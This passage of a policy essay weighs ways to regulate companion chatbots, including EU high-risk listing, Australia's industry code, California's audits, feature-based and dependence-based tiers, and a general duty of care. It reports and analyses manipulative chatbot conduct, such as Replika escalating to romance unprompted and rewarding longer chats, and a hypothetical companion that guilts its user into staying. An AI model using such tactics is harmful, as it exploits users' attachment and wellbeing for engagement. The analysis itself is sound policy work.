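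### Could the Commission add companions to Annex III?

The simplest proposal is to use the EU's existing high-risk tier. Rauh and colleagues recommend classifying AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential" as high-risk. They suggest updating Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, using the criteria in Article 7. Providers would then have to assess safety before launch, arrange human oversight and report incidents.

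The European Commission can't add companion chatbots to the EU AI Act's high-risk list on its own. Article 7 allows it to add or change high-risk uses by delegated act, but a new use must fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Companionship is not one of those areas. The Commission could perhaps add tutoring systems that befriend pupils, because education is on the list, but companion chatbots in general would need a new area, which only Parliament and the Council can create, by amending the Act. The Act requires the Commission to review periodically whether new areas are needed, so it could propose one for companionship.

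The criteria would suit companion chatbots reasonably well. They include how widely people use a system, how sensitive its data are, whether it has already caused harm, and whether the people at risk are vulnerable because of their age or circumstances. They also include the system's benefits and the protection other EU laws offer.

One criterion, which the drafters wrote with little thought of relationships, is how dependent people are on the outcome a system produces, especially if they can't reasonably opt out. That describes an applicant who needs a loan, but not the user of Product B, whose problem is that she doesn't want to opt out even though she can at any time.

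If legislators added companionship, the new entry would clearly cover Product A, the dedicated companion app. Under the broad reading in the Commission's draft guidelines, it would also cover Product B unless the provider consistently ruled out companionship. Many providers of assistants would presumably rule it out, and some of their users would grow attached anyway.

High-risk status would also impose some duties that don't suit companion chatbots. Human oversight makes sense when an official can check a computer's recommendation before refusing someone a benefit, but with a companion it could mean employees reading users' private conversations. A separate set of duties for companion chatbots, with long-term monitoring but no routine access to conversations, would be better than adding them to Annex III.

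### Australia's tiers for restricted material

Australia grades chatbots by what they are likely to produce. Its online safety code for "designated internet services" covers generative AI along with pornography sites and file-hosting services. Fraser and colleagues explain that providers must assess the risk that a system will generate restricted material, which includes sexually explicit content, material about self-harm and instructions for violence. The grade determines what they have to do:

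| Risk of restricted material | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| High | Check users' ages, control access and monitor whether these measures work |
| Medium | Either reduce the risk of harmful output or restrict access by age |

Industry drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, approved and enforces it. The maximum penalty is A$49.9 million. Providers must also handle complaints, report every year and appoint trust and safety staff.

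The code shows that a tier can work without relying on declared purpose. If Product B can write explicit stories, its provider can't avoid a higher grade by saying it sells the assistant for office work. The code also requires platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to make their customers comply, which helps it reach small companion apps that run on another company's model.

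However, the code does not measure relational harm. Suppose the provider of Product A filters out sex, violence and self-harm well enough for the app to get a low grade. The chatbot could still tell its user every night that it will be all alone until she comes back, because guilt-inducing messages are not restricted material. The code might protect a child from explicit role-play while doing little about her attachment to the app.

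Fraser and colleagues call the code the most balanced of the approaches they compare, ahead of the laws in New York and California and OpenAI's safety measures. One of the three has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner, which the paper discloses. Their praise is convincing on enforcement, but they acknowledge that the code has few measures aimed at relationships. They think its risk assessment rules could help address this, because providers must consider design features and any future guidance from the regulator. The regulator could use that guidance to ask providers to look for dependence, but the grade would still be based on restricted material unless Australia changed the code.

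### California's move from risk levels to audits

California considered risk levels for children's AI and then abandoned them. Early versions of Assembly Bill 1064, introduced in 2025, would have had a standards board set the levels by weighing the likely harm to children against the benefits. The board could have revised its criteria as research improved, which would have been useful because so much is still unknown. But companies would have had to wait for the board's regulations to learn how their products would be classified.

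The legislature dropped the levels before passing the bill. The final version barred any companion chatbot for children that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because the restriction was so broad that it could have kept children from using chatbots altogether.

The law that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 relies on audits and on assessments of the risks to children. A tiered law presumes a product's level of risk from a few facts about it. An assessment requires the provider to examine the product itself, so it can cover facts that no legislator thought to list. For example, the provider of Product B might find that teenagers talk to the assistant mostly after midnight.

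The value of an audit depends on the standard it applies. An auditor can check whether a provider carried out its plan or whether its crisis messages appear when they should. Attachment is much harder to audit because researchers have not agreed on how much is harmful. California's experience shows that a legislature can require providers to look for risks without first sorting their products into tiers. The state never tried risk tiers, so its experience doesn't show that they would have failed.

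### Tiers based on relationship features

A tier could instead depend on features that build attachment. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC recommend stricter requirements for "more immersive" companions. The four main features they identify are memory, mirroring of the user's feelings, human-like design and constant availability. In their tests, Replika moved from friendship to a romantic relationship without an explicit request, and it awarded points for every message, with more for longer ones. Snapchat's My AI refused to flirt with a user who appeared to be a minor. It would be sensible for a law to treat these two products differently.

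The apps Rauh and colleagues examined are harder to rank. The table shows how many times the researchers noted each kind of feature.

| App | Human-like features | Misleading, hidden or delayed information | Designs that steer choices | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradot | 58 | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Replika | 51 | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Nomi | 25 | 15 | 22 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 19 | 14 | 21 | 3 |
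| Linky | 18 | 14 | 20 | 33 |

A tier based on human-like features would put Paradot and Replika at the top and Linky at the bottom, even though Linky has gambling-style games and sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. The counts don't measure severity and describe only a new user's experience, but the order changes so much from column to column that a legislator would have to decide which features matter most. The research offers little guidance on that. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately warm chatbots produced more attachment than the warmest ones, so adding up features could even produce the wrong tier.

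Inspectors would sometimes disagree as well. Rauh and colleagues disagreed on about 6% of their observations on average, but on about 12% of those in an open-ended category for new kinds of manipulative design. They were unsure when an ordinary reward for inviting friends became exploitative. A law could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming specific features. For example, an inspector could confirm in a few minutes that Linky, Paradot and Replika all have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character.

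A legislator can prohibit a single feature that is clearly harmful, as New York has done for minors. A risk tier is more useful when the danger comes from a combination of features. A persona, unprompted messages and charges for closeness might each be acceptable, but together they could justify requiring a provider to study how its users are doing after six months.

Assigning tiers by feature fails for Product B, which has memory and a voice but no romantic persona or relationship points. If memory and voice were enough for the higher tier, nearly every modern assistant would belong there. Otherwise, the tier would not cover Product B or its user. No list of features can separate her assistant from the one her neighbour uses for spreadsheets, because they are the same product, so any system that assigns tiers by product has this limit.

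### Tiers based on measured dependence

Measuring dependence directly could avoid that problem. A provider would check a sample of conversations for signs that users were relying too heavily on the chatbot, and the product would move to a higher tier if there were too many. Product B could then qualify for the higher tier because of what its users do, regardless of what its provider advertises.

Work by Nguyen and colleagues suggests this is partly feasible. Open-source models could recognise most of the 14 signs they studied. But some signs are very common. The user treated the chatbot as a genuine companion in 58 of the 72 conversations with at least one sign. Almost any successful companion app, including those that make their users happy, would exceed a threshold that counted this sign.

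The signs were also concentrated in a few relationships. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed a sign. An average across all users could therefore be reassuring even if a small group was in serious difficulty, so a regulator would need to look at the heaviest users separately.

A law based on dependence would also have to choose between a percentage and a number of users for its threshold. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed heightened attachment. A 1% threshold would exclude ChatGPT, while a threshold of 100,000 people would include it but miss a small app on which half the users depended. A law could use both tests, as long as providers measured dependence in the same way.

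The models had the most trouble detecting rare signs, which may be the most important. None of them recognised users who said they no longer needed to talk to other people, or users who kept returning compulsively. The data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second, so the models may do better with more examples. These two signs are among those that most resemble the isolation and compulsion that worry legislators.

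Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. The researchers tested theirs on sets with one positive example for every four negative ones, but most signs are much rarer in real conversations. In 16 of 12,726 messages, users made exclusive claims on the chatbot, for example by treating it as the only one who could meet their needs. A detector that found all 16 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 127 false alarms, so about eight in nine flagged messages would be mistakes.

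Such mistakes matter much more if they affect how the provider treats individual users. In an interview with Eom and colleagues, one user said that ChatGPT's safety system had changed the tone of its reply and displayed a badge. The user felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling" and filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI. A system that classified individual users as "dependent" could make many people feel stigmatised, including some who had nothing wrong with them.

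Measured dependence would therefore work better as a reason to investigate a product than as a label for its users. A provider could report results from anonymous samples, and an unusual result could lead to an audit. The regulator would have to specify the method and check it, because a provider measuring its own customers would have an incentive to choose a detector that finds little dependence. This would not immediately help the user of Product B, but it might show that many people are like her.

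### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues see the underlying problem as the power that providers gain by controlling intimacy on a large scale. They think even well-designed risk rules would be too narrow because such rules deal only with particular dangers. They propose a general duty of care that would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. Specific rules would remain, but complying with them would not be enough to satisfy the duty.

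The proposal is based on the principle that those who benefit from other people's reliance owe them something in return. This principle is found in many areas of law, including negligence, employment and consumer law. It fits companion apps well because their providers sell a relationship and invite customers to rely on it. It fits an office assistant less well, but a provider that keeps earning money from users it knows are dependent also benefits from their reliance.

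This duty is the best available answer to Product B. It would apply without anyone having to decide whether the assistant was a companion. If the provider's records showed that some users talked to it every night and had stopped seeing their friends, dependence would be foreseeable, and the provider would have to take reasonable steps to address it. That might mean testing whether the assistant encourages users to keep in touch with other people. The duty would also cover manipulative techniques that legislators have not yet thought of.

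The proposal understates the difference between its two parts. Companies already deal with duties to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A duty to act in someone's best interests is closer to what a trustee owes, and it would be difficult to apply to a chatbot. Suppose the user of Product B says she is happier than she has been for years. To decide whether ending the relationship would be good for her, the provider would need to know a great deal about her life and judge how she should live it. The duty to take reasonable steps seems worth adopting without the second duty.

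The main drawback of a duty of care is legal uncertainty. Suppose the provider of Product A wants to know whether its persona can say "I missed you". New York's law is fairly clear on this for minors. Under a duty of care, the provider might have to wait for a regulator or a court to decide, and could meanwhile remove harmless warmth as a precaution. Small companies may have to guess at the legal risk, which large ones can pay lawyers to estimate.

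Fraser and colleagues expect providers to demand more detail. Under the same pressure, they write, the United Kingdom moved from a planned broad duty of care for online platforms to fairly specific rules, and companies that follow those rules are protected from liability. Fraser and colleagues call this "risk regulation by another name". They would limit the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness, and have regulators and industry develop guidance together. They leave a full account of how the duty would work to later research.

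Guidance could reduce the uncertainty without replacing the duty. British workplace safety law has combined a general duty on employers with detailed regulations and codes of practice since 1974. But safety inspectors have decades of accident records, while a chatbot regulator would start with a handful of studies. It would make sense to begin with the harms providers can already foresee, such as encouraging suicide or using guilt to keep people talking, and to extend the guidance as evidence accumulates.

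Who enforces the duty also matters. If users had to sue for damages, they would again have to prove that the chatbot caused their harm. A regulator could act because a provider had ignored a foreseeable risk, without proving that the chatbot had harmed a particular person.

### Overbreadth, adult autonomy and lost benefits

Any test that covers Product B from its first day will also cover assistants that nobody confides in. As with the broad definitions in some US states, this matters little if the duties are light. But requiring a long-term study of users' friendships would be wasteful for most assistants. Broad coverage is easier to defend if the heavier duties apply only where a provider sells companionship or finds signs of dependence.

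Adults may object that their relationships with chatbots are private. The 20 long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed generally wanted some rules, but not a ban. Many supported age limits and intervention in a crisis, while one opposed safeguards that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". The researchers recruited these users from online communities for companion users, so the sample leaves out people who quit after a bad experience.

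Some interviewees also said they knew they were dependent. That makes their consent less reassuring, but their wishes still matter. A law that ignored what people wanted whenever they were attached to something could justify almost any restriction. A better distinction is between what users choose and what providers add to keep them using the product. The 40-year-old woman who says goodnight to Product A chose an affectionate partner, but she did not ask for one that makes her feel guilty about going to sleep. A rule could ban that tactic without restricting the affection.

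The potential loss of benefits is a stronger reason for caution. Fraser and colleagues note that companions can provide support during stress or bereavement. One user in the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied credited a chatbot with keeping her alive, although they also counted her case among those of relational harm. A rule that removed her companion would protect her from that harm but might put her life at risk.

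Sudden changes to a chatbot can hurt people even when made for good reasons. One of Eom's interviewees described a change of model as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". Whatever test legislators use to decide which chatbots to regulate, providers should have to give notice of major changes and phase them in where safety allows. Eom and colleagues also suggest letting users take their data elsewhere and appeal against disruptive safety measures. These protections would help people attached to companion chatbots or general assistants, including those who would never call their assistant a companion.
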